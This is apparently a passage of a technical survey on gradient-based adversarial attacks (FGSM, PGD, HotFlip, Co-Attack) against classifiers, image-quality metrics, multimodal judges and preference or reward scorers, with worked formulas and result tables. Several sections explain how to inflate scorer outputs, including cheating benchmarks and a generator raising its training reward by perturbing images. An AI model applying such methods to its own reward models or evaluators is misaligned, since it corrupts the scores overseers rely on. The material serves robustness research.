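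A network can also resist FGSM through gradient masking, where the gradient at the original image is zero or misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby. An attack that takes several steps can often get past a misleading first gradient because it computes a new one at each step. But if the gradient is zero almost everywhere, PGD fails too. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model whose class scores were so large that the probability of the correct label rounded to 1. The computed loss was therefore flat, and 100 steps of PGD achieved very little. Dividing all the class scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and the model's apparent robustness fell sharply.

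Mądry and colleagues found masking in their own MNIST network. Under an L2 budget, PGD failed to find any adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, a change big enough to alter what some digits look like to a person. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, and no gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile than PGD had suggested. PGD probably failed because the network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which makes the gradient zero over wide ranges.

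### A collapse that the training attack does not reveal

Training against FGSM can appear to work for a long time and then fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network continued to resist FGSM. The researchers repeated the training, saving the network every 100 batches, and found that accuracy on clean images rose while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. A developer who monitored only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would have missed the collapse.

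Researchers agree less on the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to the limited range of directions that a single step explores. In its comparison, networks trained on FGSM gave much more uniform predictions for the adversarial examples of a class than networks trained on PGD. But the perturbations were less alike under FGSM training, so the network can't simply have memorised one fixed pattern per class.

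Both label leaking and catastrophic overfitting make an FGSM-only test nearly useless as evidence of robustness. A successful FGSM attack shows a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was too weak. As an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can already turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

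### One step and many steps on vision-language models

Most of these comparisons use small classifiers, but the gap also appears in models closer to the multimodal judges that developers use as preference scorers. Tao and colleagues attacked the image encoders of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, and asked the models questions from TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs. In half of the tests, the prompt also included text that a character-recognition program had extracted from the image.

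| Model | Prompt | Accuracy before attack | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Question only | 47.3% | 37.2% | 22.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Question and extracted text | 58.5% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| PrismVLM | Question only | 56.9% | 41.3% | 26.1% |
| PrismVLM | Question and extracted text | 61.9% | 49.7% | 31.4% |

PGD reduced accuracy by about two to four times as many points as FGSM. Tao and colleagues also tried three attacks that take the steps in more elaborate ways, and the best of them reduced accuracy by at most 4.4 points more than PGD. Going from one step to many made a much larger difference than refining the steps. They don't report the budget or the number of steps for this test, so the figures can be used to compare these attacks with each other but not with results from other papers.

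### The case for one step

FGSM remains in use mainly because it takes little compute. It reduces computation the most in adversarial training, where the developer has to attack every batch of images. Seven-step PGD adds seven forward and backward passes to the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eight times as long as usual, compared with twice as long for FGSM.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid the collapse while keeping the single step. According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent catastrophic overfitting, and later methods adjust the step size during training or penalise unusual examples. Pretraining may also help. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a network trained from scratch on FGSM examples with ε = 8 had almost no robustness to PGD.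 When the researchers started from a pretrained network and adjusted only a small share of its weights, FGSM training stayed stable up to ε = 16 or 24, depending on which weights they adjusted. Most preference scorers also start from a pretrained model, although these experiments used an ordinary classification task.

One-step perturbations can also survive printing and photographing better than iterative ones. In one test, Kurakin and colleagues used 102 images on which the attack had worked with high confidence before printing. At ε = 16, printing and photographing undid the attack for 5.1% of the FGSM images, 60.0% of those from the basic iterative method, and 87.5% of those that targeted the least likely class. The researchers suggest that iterative methods rely on subtler combinations of pixel changes, which the camera is more likely to destroy.

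The iterative method's advantage was less consistent on randomly chosen images. At ε = 16, it was stronger on the original files, leaving 28.4% accuracy compared with 36.3% for FGSM. In photos of the images, FGSM was stronger, leaving 36.4% compared with 49.0% for the iterative method. But at ε = 4, the iterative method remained slightly stronger even in the photos. Each test used only about 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

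Extra steps can also make an attack transfer less well to other models. Tao and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50 and tried them on Inception v3. The basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 on 37.1% of images after two steps but only 15.5% after 20. Ten steps fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.7% of the time. The later steps adapt the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that Inception v3 doesn't share. Tao and colleagues found that momentum and step sizes that only shrink both reduce the problem.

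Speed matters most when an attack has to run inside another product. *IOI* (Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin, 2024) attacks no-reference quality metrics, which rate how good an image or video frame looks without comparing it with an original. Such a metric is much like a preference scorer without a prompt. Public benchmarks use these metrics to rank video-processing software, and a developer who wanted to cheat would have to raise the score without slowing the software down. The attack takes one FGSM step along the gradient of the metric's score, then confines the change to textured areas, where viewers are less likely to notice it. It took 0.028 seconds per image, compared with 0.025 for FGSM alone, and raised the scores of three metrics by an average of 7.7% of their range. In a study with 685 participants, viewers rated its videos above those of every rival one-step attack with the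 same target gain.

The researchers also tested whether the same computing time is better spent on fewer frames. On one video, they compared a single FGSM step on every frame with up to ten steps on every tenth frame. More steps raised the score of each attacked frame further, but the average over the whole video was highest with one step per frame and fell steadily as the steps were concentrated on fewer frames. The weaker attack on every frame therefore does better on a benchmark that averages over frames.

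More steps still help an attacker who has a single image and no time limit. With ε unchanged, IOI's gain on the metric PaQ-2-PiQ was 7.3% after one step and 13% after ten, with no further gain after twenty. The one-step perturbations were also less robust than Kurakin's photographs might suggest. Shrinking the frames to 80% of their size reduced the average gain on video from 14.6% to 1.0%. The perturbations also transferred poorly to other metrics. The images that raised PaQ-2-PiQ's score by 7.3% lowered the scores of the other two metrics by 3.6% and 6.3%.

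## What replaces the class label when the output is a preference score?

An attack on a classifier moves an image towards or away from a label. A preference scorer gives the image a number such as 21.7. No score is wrong in itself, and a single image has no decision boundary to cross. FGSM and PGD still work because they only need a quantity with a gradient, but the attacker has to choose that quantity and decide how much change counts as success. Researchers first faced these choices with no-reference image-quality models, such as the ones that IOI attacks.

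### Four objectives

Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels of the image under attack, with the prompt p held fixed. The attacker can choose among four goals:

| Goal | Quantity to maximise | FGSM perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the score | s(p, x + δ) | ε · sign(g) |
| Lower the score | −s(p, x + δ) | −ε · sign(g) |
| Reach a chosen value c | −(s(p, x + δ) − c)² | ε · sign(g) if the score is below c, −ε · sign(g) if it is above |
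| Put B ahead of A by changing B | s(p, B + δ) − s(p, A) | ε · sign(g), computed on B |

Every row uses either g or −g because a score can only go up or down, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*. An attack on a classifier with 1,000 categories could instead target any of 999 wrong labels.

Aiming for a chosen score is useful when an image has to pass a data filter without standing out, or when a set of images has to end up in a particular order. Suppose the score is 21 and the target is 24. The gradient of −(s − 24)² is then 6g, so the attack raises the score. If the score overshoots to 25, the gradient becomes −2g and the attack lowers it. *Beyond Score Changes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks image-quality models this way with ten signed steps. The paper's formula correctly subtracts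 the gradient of the squared distance to the target, but its pseudocode has a plus sign, which would drive the score away from the target.

An attacker who wants to move the score in either direction might try to maximise its squared change from the original, (s(p, x + δ) − s(p, x))². The gradient of this objective is exactly zero at the unaltered image, because the change there is zero, so FGSM does nothing. PGD works only because it starts from a randomly altered image, and that random start also determines whether the score rises or falls. Zhang and colleagues instead measured the difference between the score and the average human rating, and began by randomly adding −1, 0 or 1 out of 255 to each pixel value.

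### When a pair gives the same gradient as one image

To put B ahead of A by changing B, the attacker maximises s(p, B + δ) − s(p, A). The second term doesn't contain δ, so it drops out of the gradient. Reversing the pair therefore takes the same steps as raising B's score, except that the attacker can stop once B scores higher than A.

Using the Bradley–Terry probability P that people prefer B, instead of the raw score, doesn't change the attack. The gradient of log P with respect to B's pixels is (1 − P) · g, a positive multiple of g. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, and L2 PGD rescales it to a fixed length, so the factor 1 − P has no effect on either. The same holds for any increasing function of the score. In practice the raw score is safer, because a computer may round a P close to 1 to exactly 1. The gradient then vanishes, as it did in the classifier with oversized class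 scores that Croce and Hein examined.

The equivalence fails in four situations:

- The attacker can change both images. A then needs a perturbation of its own, computed from the gradient of A's score and pointing down. Under the linear approximation, the two gains add up.
- The attacker has to apply one pattern to both images, as with a filter or a watermark. The relevant gradient is the difference between the two images' gradients, and a pattern that raises both scores equally achieves nothing.
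- The scorer outputs a spread as well as a mean, like HPSv3. If B is behind, a wider spread moves the predicted preference towards 50%, so the gradient of P also includes a term for the spread.
- The scorer takes both images at once, like RewardDance. B then has no score of its own, and the gradient for B's pixels depends on what A looks like.

An attacker can also try to raise one image's score for many prompts at once. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with CLIP scores.

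Judges are harder to attack directly when they generate the rating as text. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, broke the prompt into yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and positions, then used 100 steps of PGD to raise the log-probability that the model answers "Yes". They targeted a single word because gradient attacks lose precise control over longer outputs. A second term in the objective pulled the model's internal representation of the image towards the average for images that had scored well. Neither term includes the judge's rating, so the attacker has to check afterwards that the rating rose too.

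### The gradient of a cosine

For a dual encoder, the first part of the gradient has a simple formula. Let u be the image network's output before normalisation, so that v = u / ‖u‖, and let t be the text vector, which already has length one. The cosine is

c = (t · u) / ‖u‖

The quotient rule gives two terms, t / ‖u‖ and −(t · u) u / ‖u‖³, which combine into

gradient of c with respect to u = (t − c v) / ‖u‖

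The attack moves u in the direction of the text vector t, after removing the part of t that points along v. That part would only make u longer, and normalisation cancels any change in length. For t = (1, 0) and u = (3, 4), the length of u is 5, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the cosine c is 0.6. The gradient is (0.64, −0.48) / 5 = (0.128, −0.096), which is at right angles to u. Adding it to u gives (3.128, 3.904) and raises the cosine from 0.6 to about 0.625.

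The length of this gradient is √(1 − c²) / ‖u‖. It shrinks to zero only when the image vector points exactly along the text vector or exactly away from it. At a cosine of 0.22 it is 98% of its maximum. A confident classifier's loss is nearly flat at an unaltered image, but a cosine score has no such flat region at ordinary values. (The image network can still have one.)

To reach the pixels, the attacker applies the chain rule. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to the image, with one row for each entry of u and one column for each pixel value. Then

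g = (T / ‖u‖) · Jᵀ (t − c v)

If u has 1,024 entries, J has about 154 million for a 224 by 224 image. Backpropagation computes the product without storing J, by starting from the vector t − c v and working back through the image network in one pass. PGD has to repeat this at every step because J, c and v change with the image, but the text vector stays the same. The scale T multiplies every entry of g by the same positive number, so FGSM and PGD take the same steps whatever T is.

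### A reversal worked through

T does matter for the predicted preference. Take the prompt "the moon is over the cow", and suppose the image with the cow above the moon has a cosine of 0.21 and the correct image 0.22. With a scale of 100, the scores are 21 and 22. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the wrong image a 27% chance of being preferred:

1 / (1 + e^−(21 − 22)) = 0.27

If an attack raises its cosine to 0.24, its score is 24 and the chance becomes 88%:

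1 / (1 + e^−(24 − 22)) = 0.88

To gain three points, the image vector has to turn by less than two degrees, from 77.9° to 76.1° away from the text vector. Under the linear approximation, this gain requires ‖g‖₁ to be at least 96 at ε = 8/255, which is an average absolute gradient of about 0.0006 across the 150,528 pixel values. A tie requires a third of that gradient.

With a scale of 50, the order would be the same, but the two probabilities would be 38% and 73%. Published scores fit a scale near 100 for PickScore. The average PickScores of 21.70 and 22.82 before and after training a generator would then correspond to cosines of about 0.22 and 0.23. According to *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), CLIP's cosines are typically around 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for non-matching ones. A scale of 50 would require average cosines of 0.43 or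 more, which is well above that range and would be plausible only if the extra training on preferences had raised them a lot. This is only a consistency check. In the example code on the model's Hugging Face page, the scale T is the exponential of a number stored with the weights, so anyone who has downloaded them can print the exact value.

Closing the score gap between two images may not be enough to reverse the preference. When Kirstain and colleagues tested PickScore, they counted a pair as a tie if the two predicted probabilities differed by less than a threshold, which they tuned separately for each model. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, an image would need to lead by about 0.2 points in score to count as the winner.

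### What counts as success

A tester attacking a classifier can count how many labels changed, but with a preference score the tester has to set a threshold or report the size of the change. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models*, proposed a threshold called a "score boundary". An attack meant to raise the score succeeds at level γ if it moves the score by more than a fraction γ of the distance to the highest human rating in the dataset. For an attack meant to lower the score, the distance is to the lowest rating. If an image scores 40 and the highest rating is 90, success at γ = 0.2 means raising the score above 50. ImageReward scores have no fixed maximum, so a tester would first have to choose one.

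A pass mark can also hide how little has changed. In the same paper, random noise made a classifier get 92.6% of images wrong but moved quality scores by an average of only 2.09 points out of 100. The noise must have been strong, since classifiers usually cope with light noise. Four common measures miss different things:

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | Mean of the new score minus the old one | Rises and falls cancel out, and the ranking may not change |
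| Change relative to spread | Change divided by the standard deviation for ordinary images | The result depends on which ordinary images the tester picks |
| Reversal rate | Share of pairs whose order flips | A flip across a tiny gap counts as much as a large one |
| Rank correlation | Agreement between two orderings of the same images | Adding the same amount to every score has no effect |

*Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025) reports that ImageReward scores typically lie between −2 and +2, so one point is a quarter of the usual range. At a scale of 100, CLIP's typical cosines for matching and non-matching images differ by 20 points, and one PickScore point is a twentieth of that gap. Yet ImageReward and PickScore both learned from the Bradley–Terry loss, under which a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. Ban and colleagues call such a model's output a preference logit, meaning that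 differences between scores are log-odds. The log-odds measure how strongly the scorer favours the altered image, while the spread shows whether that image's score would be unusual. The most relevant spread is that of several ordinary images for the same prompt, since the altered image competes with them.

In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) compared 15 quality models after rescaling each model's scores so that unaltered images scored between 0 and 1. Averaged over all attacks, the scores of the weakest model, FPR, rose by 2.59, more than two and a half times the range of its ordinary scores. Which model looked most robust depended on the measure. MANIQA had the smallest average gain, at 0.10, but META-IQA came first on a logarithmic measure that compares each change with the largest change possible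 for that image.

An attack can also move scores in the wrong direction. Antsiferova and colleagues measured how far the distribution of scores shifted, counting upward shifts as positive. On the model HyperIQA, FGSM was meant to raise the scores but produced a shift of −0.41, while the iterative version produced +1.37. Reporting only the size of the change would have made FGSM look partly successful.

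A change in score should also be compared with the change caused by random noise. Wang and colleagues tested a judge built on Qwen2.5-VL that rated images out of 100. Under one rating prompt, an existing attack with a budget of 8/255 raised the average rating by 0.93 points. Random noise raised it by 0.80, so nearly all of the attack's apparent gain could come from simply disturbing the image. Blurring lowered the rating by 12.0 points, which is reasonable for a blurry image.

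Antsiferova and colleagues summarise three kinds of error identified in older research on quality models. In a false ordering, the model ranks two images the opposite way from people. In a false differentiation, it gives different scores to images that people rate the same. In a false tie, it misses a difference that people see. An attack that raises an image's score without visibly changing it creates a false differentiation between the image and its original. If the attack also moves the image above one that people prefer, it creates a false ordering.

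For a whole set of images, the usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation:

1 − 6 · (sum of squared rank changes) / (N(N² − 1))

N is the number of images, and the result is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely. In *Beyond Score Changes*, Yang and colleagues showed that large score changes can leave the order almost intact. One earlier attack moved the scores of the model DBCNN by an average of 10.1 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered their rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.868 to 0.842.

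Their own attack chooses a target score for each image, then uses the squared-distance objective to move the image's score towards it. The targets must be well separated, because otherwise scores can land close to them without changing the ranking. For example, if three images start at 3, 2 and 1, targets of 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01 would reverse their order. But if the attack reaches 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98, every score is within 0.03 of its target and the images keep their original order. With separated targets and ε = 0.005, a little over one step out of 255, the attack lowered DBCNN's correlation with human ratings to −0.716. Images moved by an average of 110 places in a set of 232, compared with an average of 116 for a complete reversal and about 77 for a random shuffle.

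This attack requires control over every image in the set. Someone who submits images to a leaderboard controls only their own, so the best they can do is raise those images' scores. Rank correlation for a preference scorer is also meaningful only among images for the same prompt, because training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare.

Different measures can favour different attacks. In *SEGA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) lowered scores above 50 and raised the rest. They reported both absolute changes and rank correlations because the increases and decreases would nearly cancel in a signed average. Against HyperIQA, the rival attack OUAP changed scores by 16.8 points, compared with 12.2 for SEGA. But SEGA disrupted the order more, leaving a rank correlation with the original scores of 0.675, compared with 0.733 for OUAP.

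### When the changed score may be right

All these measures assume that the image is still as good as before, but noise can make it worse. Zhang and colleagues attacked BRISQUE, an older quality model, using projected gradient steps with a budget of 8/255. The subject of the photograph remained clear, but speckle spoiled the picture. A lower score after such an attack may therefore be correct.

The objection is weaker when the attack raises the score, because visible noise rarely improves a picture. A rise is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the model than a fall of the same size, though a perturbation that brightens or sharpens an image could still justify a higher score.

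Zhang and colleagues answered the objection by having people check the images. They replaced the fixed budget with a trade-off, maximising

−D(x, x₀) + λ (f(x) − q)²

where x₀ is the original image, D is a measure of visible difference, f is the quality model, q is the average human rating of the original and λ sets how much a changed score is worth. They gave several reasons for avoiding a fixed limit. No formula reliably predicts what people can see, and the right limit would differ from image to image, which makes it hard to set. PGD also seemed to converge very slowly under such a limit, and it tends to use up the whole budget even when a smaller change would be harder to notice.

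The researchers attacked four quality models, using four versions of D, 12 starting images and 32 values of λ for each combination, producing 6,144 candidate images. Fifteen people then judged whether candidates looked different from their originals, seeing each image for one second with half a second of grey in between. A candidate passed if people failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time. From those that passed, they kept the one with the largest change in score.

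For all four quality models, rank correlation with human ratings on the 12 originals and their 12 altered copies fell from between 0.91 and 0.97 to between −0.18 and 0.24. Nearly all the pixel changes were smaller than 4/255, half the budget that had produced visible speckle in the BRISQUE example. Twelve images is a small sample, and someone who could zoom in or switch between versions without a time limit might notice more. Even so, differences this hard to see can't justify such large changes in predicted quality.

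Running a study like this for every attack is expensive, so most researchers use a perceptual distance instead. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images. Other methods estimate how much each pixel can change before people notice, and limit the perturbation accordingly. Zhang and colleagues warn that two images at the same distance from an original can differ drastically in quality, and that models of visibility may have adversarial examples too. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared 15 similarity measures with human ratings of how real adversarial images looked. For TOPIQ, one of the 15, the correlation rarely exceeded 0.3, and it was slightly negative for one attack that changes colours. The attacks targeted classifiers and weren't limited to small pixel changes, so the measures may do better on the subtler changes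 that FGSM and PGD make.

Preference scorers allow a more direct test, because their scores predict what people will choose. In the worked example, the altered image scores 24 and the original scores 21, which predicts that 95% of people would prefer the altered copy. A tester can show people both versions with the prompt and ask which they like better. If the choices split about evenly, the scorer is wrong, even if people can see the perturbation. Around 400 independent judgements are enough to estimate the split to within five percentage points.

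## Why can the same step not be taken on the words?

Backpropagation can compute a gradient for the prompt as well as the image, but the text gradient is much harder to use. The model splits a prompt into tokens, which are units of text from a fixed list, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The gradient gives the change in score if an embedding moved slightly, but usually no text produces the resulting embedding.

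Pixel values are also discrete, but the steps between them are small. An 8-bit image stores each value as one of 256 levels, so rounding changes a value by at most half a level, while a typical attack can change it by up to eight. Most of the perturbation therefore survives rounding, although other processing between the file and the model can weaken it.

### Rounding to the nearest token

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, each with a two-dimensional embedding. The prompt ends in "cow", and the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding of "cow" is (0.2, 0.3). With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves this embedding from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1).

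| Token | Embedding | Distance from (0.1, 0.1) | Estimated gain from replacing "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | (0, 0) | 0.14 | 0 |
| goat | (1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.2 |
| sea | (0, 2) | 1.90 | 0.6 |

The nearest token is still "cow", so rounding undoes the step, as it does for every ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.6 the embedding lands on (0.6, 0.6), where the nearest token is "goat", and the whole word changes. Taking more steps doesn't help if PGD takes steps of 0.1 and rounds after each one, because every step starts again from "cow".

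A larger step can also end at the wrong token. The last column shows the gradient multiplied by the full difference between two embeddings, which for "sea" is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. By this estimate, "sea" is three times as useful as "goat", but (0.6, 0.6) rounds to "goat" because "goat" is closer to that point.

### PGD on embeddings

The attacker can skip the rounding and give the model the altered embeddings directly. PGD then works as it does on pixels, usually with an L2 budget. But no sequence of tokens has those embeddings, so nobody can type the result into a prompt box. The attack is only available to someone who runs the model and can bypass its lookup table.

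Perturbing embeddings is still useful for training, where the developer controls the whole model. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) perturb the embeddings of the instruction given to a vision-language model. They take four steps and limit the perturbation to 10% of the typical embedding length. Their reward comes from checking a written answer, and this check has no gradient, so at each step they sample four answers and move the embeddings in the direction that makes the low-reward answers more likely.

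An attacker can also use embeddings that match no real text if they are needed only to compute an image. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) searches for embeddings near the name of an object in the picture and uses them to guide a perturbation of the object's pixels, which produces an ordinary image.

### Gradient-guided swaps

HotFlip, from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, considers only changes that produce real text. It estimates the gain from replacing token a with token b as

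g · (e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and g is the gradient at a. This is the calculation in the last column of the toy example, so HotFlip would choose "sea". It uses the same linear approximation as FGSM, restricted to moves that end on a token.

One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate how every possible swap at every position would change the score. A prompt of ten tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 500,000 possible single swaps, and testing them exactly would take a forward pass for each. The estimate is less reliable than it is for pixels, because a swap moves the input much further and the score can change nonlinearly over that distance. An attacker would therefore use the estimate to shortlist swaps and then compute their real scores. To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps the best few partial edits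 and computes new gradients after each change.

The method was designed for models that read individual characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one story made a classifier that sorts news into four topics switch its label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Changing at most 10% of a story's characters, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of stories, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% on the altered stories.

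### A softened choice among tokens

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) replaces each token with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The model receives the average of the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. With 70% "cow", 20% "goat" and 10% "sea", the average in the toy example is (0.2, 0.2). Gradient descent works on the probabilities because they can change smoothly.

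The attack stores an adjustable number θ for each token at each position. It turns these numbers into probabilities with the Gumbel-softmax:

probability of token j = exp((θⱼ + nⱼ)/T) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Here nⱼ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and T is a temperature. Adding the noise imitates drawing a token at random, and lowering the temperature pushes the mixture towards a single token. Without the noise, if three tokens have weights of 70%, 20% and 10% at T = 1, their weights at T = 0.25 are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.04%.

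After the optimisation, the attacker draws real tokens from the final probabilities. Some of these texts fail, because the attack optimised mixtures of tokens and a prompt can contain only real ones. Guo and colleagues draw repeatedly until one text works or they reach a limit. They also add penalties for text that a language model finds unlikely and for text whose meaning differs from the original. The penalties make large changes less likely but still possible.

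The method reduced a BERT model's accuracy on the news task to 2.5%. An earlier method, BERT-Attack, which tries replacement words suggested by a language model, had reduced it to 10.6%. The newer method is more complicated than a single gradient step, because each update may have to run the target model and two other models that check fluency and meaning.

### Why ε has no natural meaning for text

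A pixel budget of 8/255 usually leaves the subject of a picture unchanged, but limiting the number of edits to a text doesn't reliably preserve its meaning. Guo and colleagues point out that a single edit, inserting "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues make the same point about changing "good" to "bad" in a film review, which they expect to change the model's prediction.

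The problem is worse for a preference scorer because the prompt determines which image is right. Changing "the moon is over the cow" to "the moon is under the cow" makes the picture of a cow floating above the moon the correct one, so the scorer should reverse its ranking. Changing it to "a cow beneath the moon" replaces most of the wording but describes much the same picture, so the ranking should stay the same. A limit on the number of changed words would allow the first edit and might forbid the second.

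Distance between embeddings is not a safe substitute, since words that appear in similar sentences can have similar embeddings but different meanings. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words, they required a word and its replacement to be the same part of speech and to have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also didn't let the attack replace common function words. Under these rules it found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. Some replaced a positive word in a negative review with a more positive one, such as "good" with "terrific".

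Training on text edits that ignore meaning can also damage a model. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trained CLIP's text encoder to give nearly the same output after small character edits. Without rules to keep the edits from changing meaning, the encoder became more robust to edits but performed significantly worse on image tasks, whereas with such rules performance fell only minimally. This is probably because some unrestricted edits create a different word, so the encoder learned to ignore a difference that mattered.

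A change in score is also weak evidence when the prompt has changed, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Suppose images A and B score 22 and 21, and paraphrasing the prompt raises the scores to 25 and 24. The predicted chance that people prefer A is still 73%. If the paraphrase gives 22 and 23, the ranking has reversed, and the scorer is wrong under at least one wording. A test that changes the prompt should therefore score at least two images under each wording and have people confirm that both wordings describe the same picture.

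### Who controls the prompt?

In most uses of a preference scorer, the attacker can't change the prompt. A benchmark's organisers choose its prompts, and a company that submits a generator supplies only the images. When a developer picks the best of several outputs, all of them come from the same user prompt. In GRPO training, the generator can raise its reward only by changing the images.

One exception is a data filter that scores images together with their captions, since someone who uploads an image and its caption can alter either one. However, a caption that no longer fits the image would defeat the purpose of the filter.

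A reward model for a chatbot scores a written response, so the attacker can change only tokens. With an image scorer, the attacker usually controls the image, where small gradient steps work, so the difficulties with text give the scorer little protection.

### Changing both, and in which order

Attacks that change both inputs mostly come from research on matching pictures with captions. An attacker can perturb each input separately, but the two changes may cancel. Suppose the image vector and the text vector point in the same direction, and each attack turns its vector by 10 degrees. The vectors end up 20 degrees apart if they turn in opposite directions, but they still match perfectly if they turn the same way.

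Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, addressed this with a method called Co-Attack. It changes the text first, using BERT-Attack to replace one token. With the new text fixed, it runs ten steps of PGD on the image with ε = 2/255. For CLIP, the image objective is

D(v′, v) + 3 · D(v′, t′)

where v and v′ are the outputs for the original and altered images, t′ is the output for the altered text, and D measures how different two outputs are. The second term pushes the image away from the text that the model will actually receive.

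The researchers change the text first because the joint objective is hard to optimise over discrete words. Once a word is chosen, the attacker can adjust the pixels in small steps to suit it, but can't adjust a word that finely to suit the pixels. The same order makes sense for raising a dual encoder's preference score. The attacker would settle the wording, compute the new text vector, and then turn the image vector towards it. If PGD ran first, it would turn the image vector towards the old text vector, which the word swap would then change.

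The next table shows how often three attacks succeeded. In caption retrieval, the model has to rank a correct caption first. In entailment, it has to judge whether a picture supports a sentence. ALBEF and TCL are fused models, like ImageReward.

| Model and task | PGD on image only | Both inputs, separately | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions (Flickr30K) | 56.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| ALBEF, captions (Flickr30K) | 66.1% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
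| ALBEF, captions (MSCOCO) | 54.3% | 60.5% | 58.8% |
| ALBEF, entailment | 77.3% | 70.6% | 79.3% |
| TCL, entailment | 72.5% | 66.5% | 76.4% |

On entailment, adding a separate text attack lowered the image attack's success rate by six or seven points. Co-Attack recovered the loss and gained a little more, though it did slightly worse than the separate attacks on MSCOCO. In the CLIP test, changing only the text succeeded 19.6% of the time, so most of the damage came from changing the pixels. Some of the text attack's successes may be correct answers to the changed text, because BERT-Attack chooses words that fit the sentence but can change its meaning.

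Later attacks kept the text-first order or alternated between text and image. *VLATTACK* (2023) ranks several altered texts by their similarity to the original and divides its remaining image steps equally among the best ones. With 20 steps left and five texts, each text would get four steps. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed the text attack, the image attack and the joint optimisation from its method in turn, and each removal weakened the method.

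Text changes may also transfer better between models than pixel changes. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) reports that text changes computed on ALBEF fooled TCL in 9.4% of caption searches, compared with 4.6% for image changes. This may be partly because a misleading word works on any model that understands it.

### Training text scorers on different attacks

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests whether training a scorer against one attack protects it from others. It covers two kinds of search model and a reward model for chatbot responses. The reward model is the most similar to an image preference scorer because it learns from pairs of responses through the same kind of loss.

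For each of 100 prompts, the researchers took three responses that people had rejected and edited each one until it outscored the preferred response. The search ran for up to 512 steps and scored 256 candidates at each. Three tests used different kinds of edits: crude ones such as typos and duplicated words, HotFlip swaps, and swaps suggested by a language model. A fourth test inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and counted any rise in score as a failure.

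For PGD training, they added a random perturbation to the token embeddings, took one projected gradient step to raise the loss, and trained on the result. For HotFlip training, they swapped tokens and penalised the model if the score went up. The results for the reward model, at medium training strength, were as follows:

| Trained against | Crude edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
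|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

PGD training reduced the success of HotFlip swaps by less than three points, compared with 27 for HotFlip training. Even training on crude edits, which uses no gradient, did better than PGD training. HotFlip attacks took an average of 94 steps against the untrained model, 123 after PGD training and 258 after HotFlip training, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

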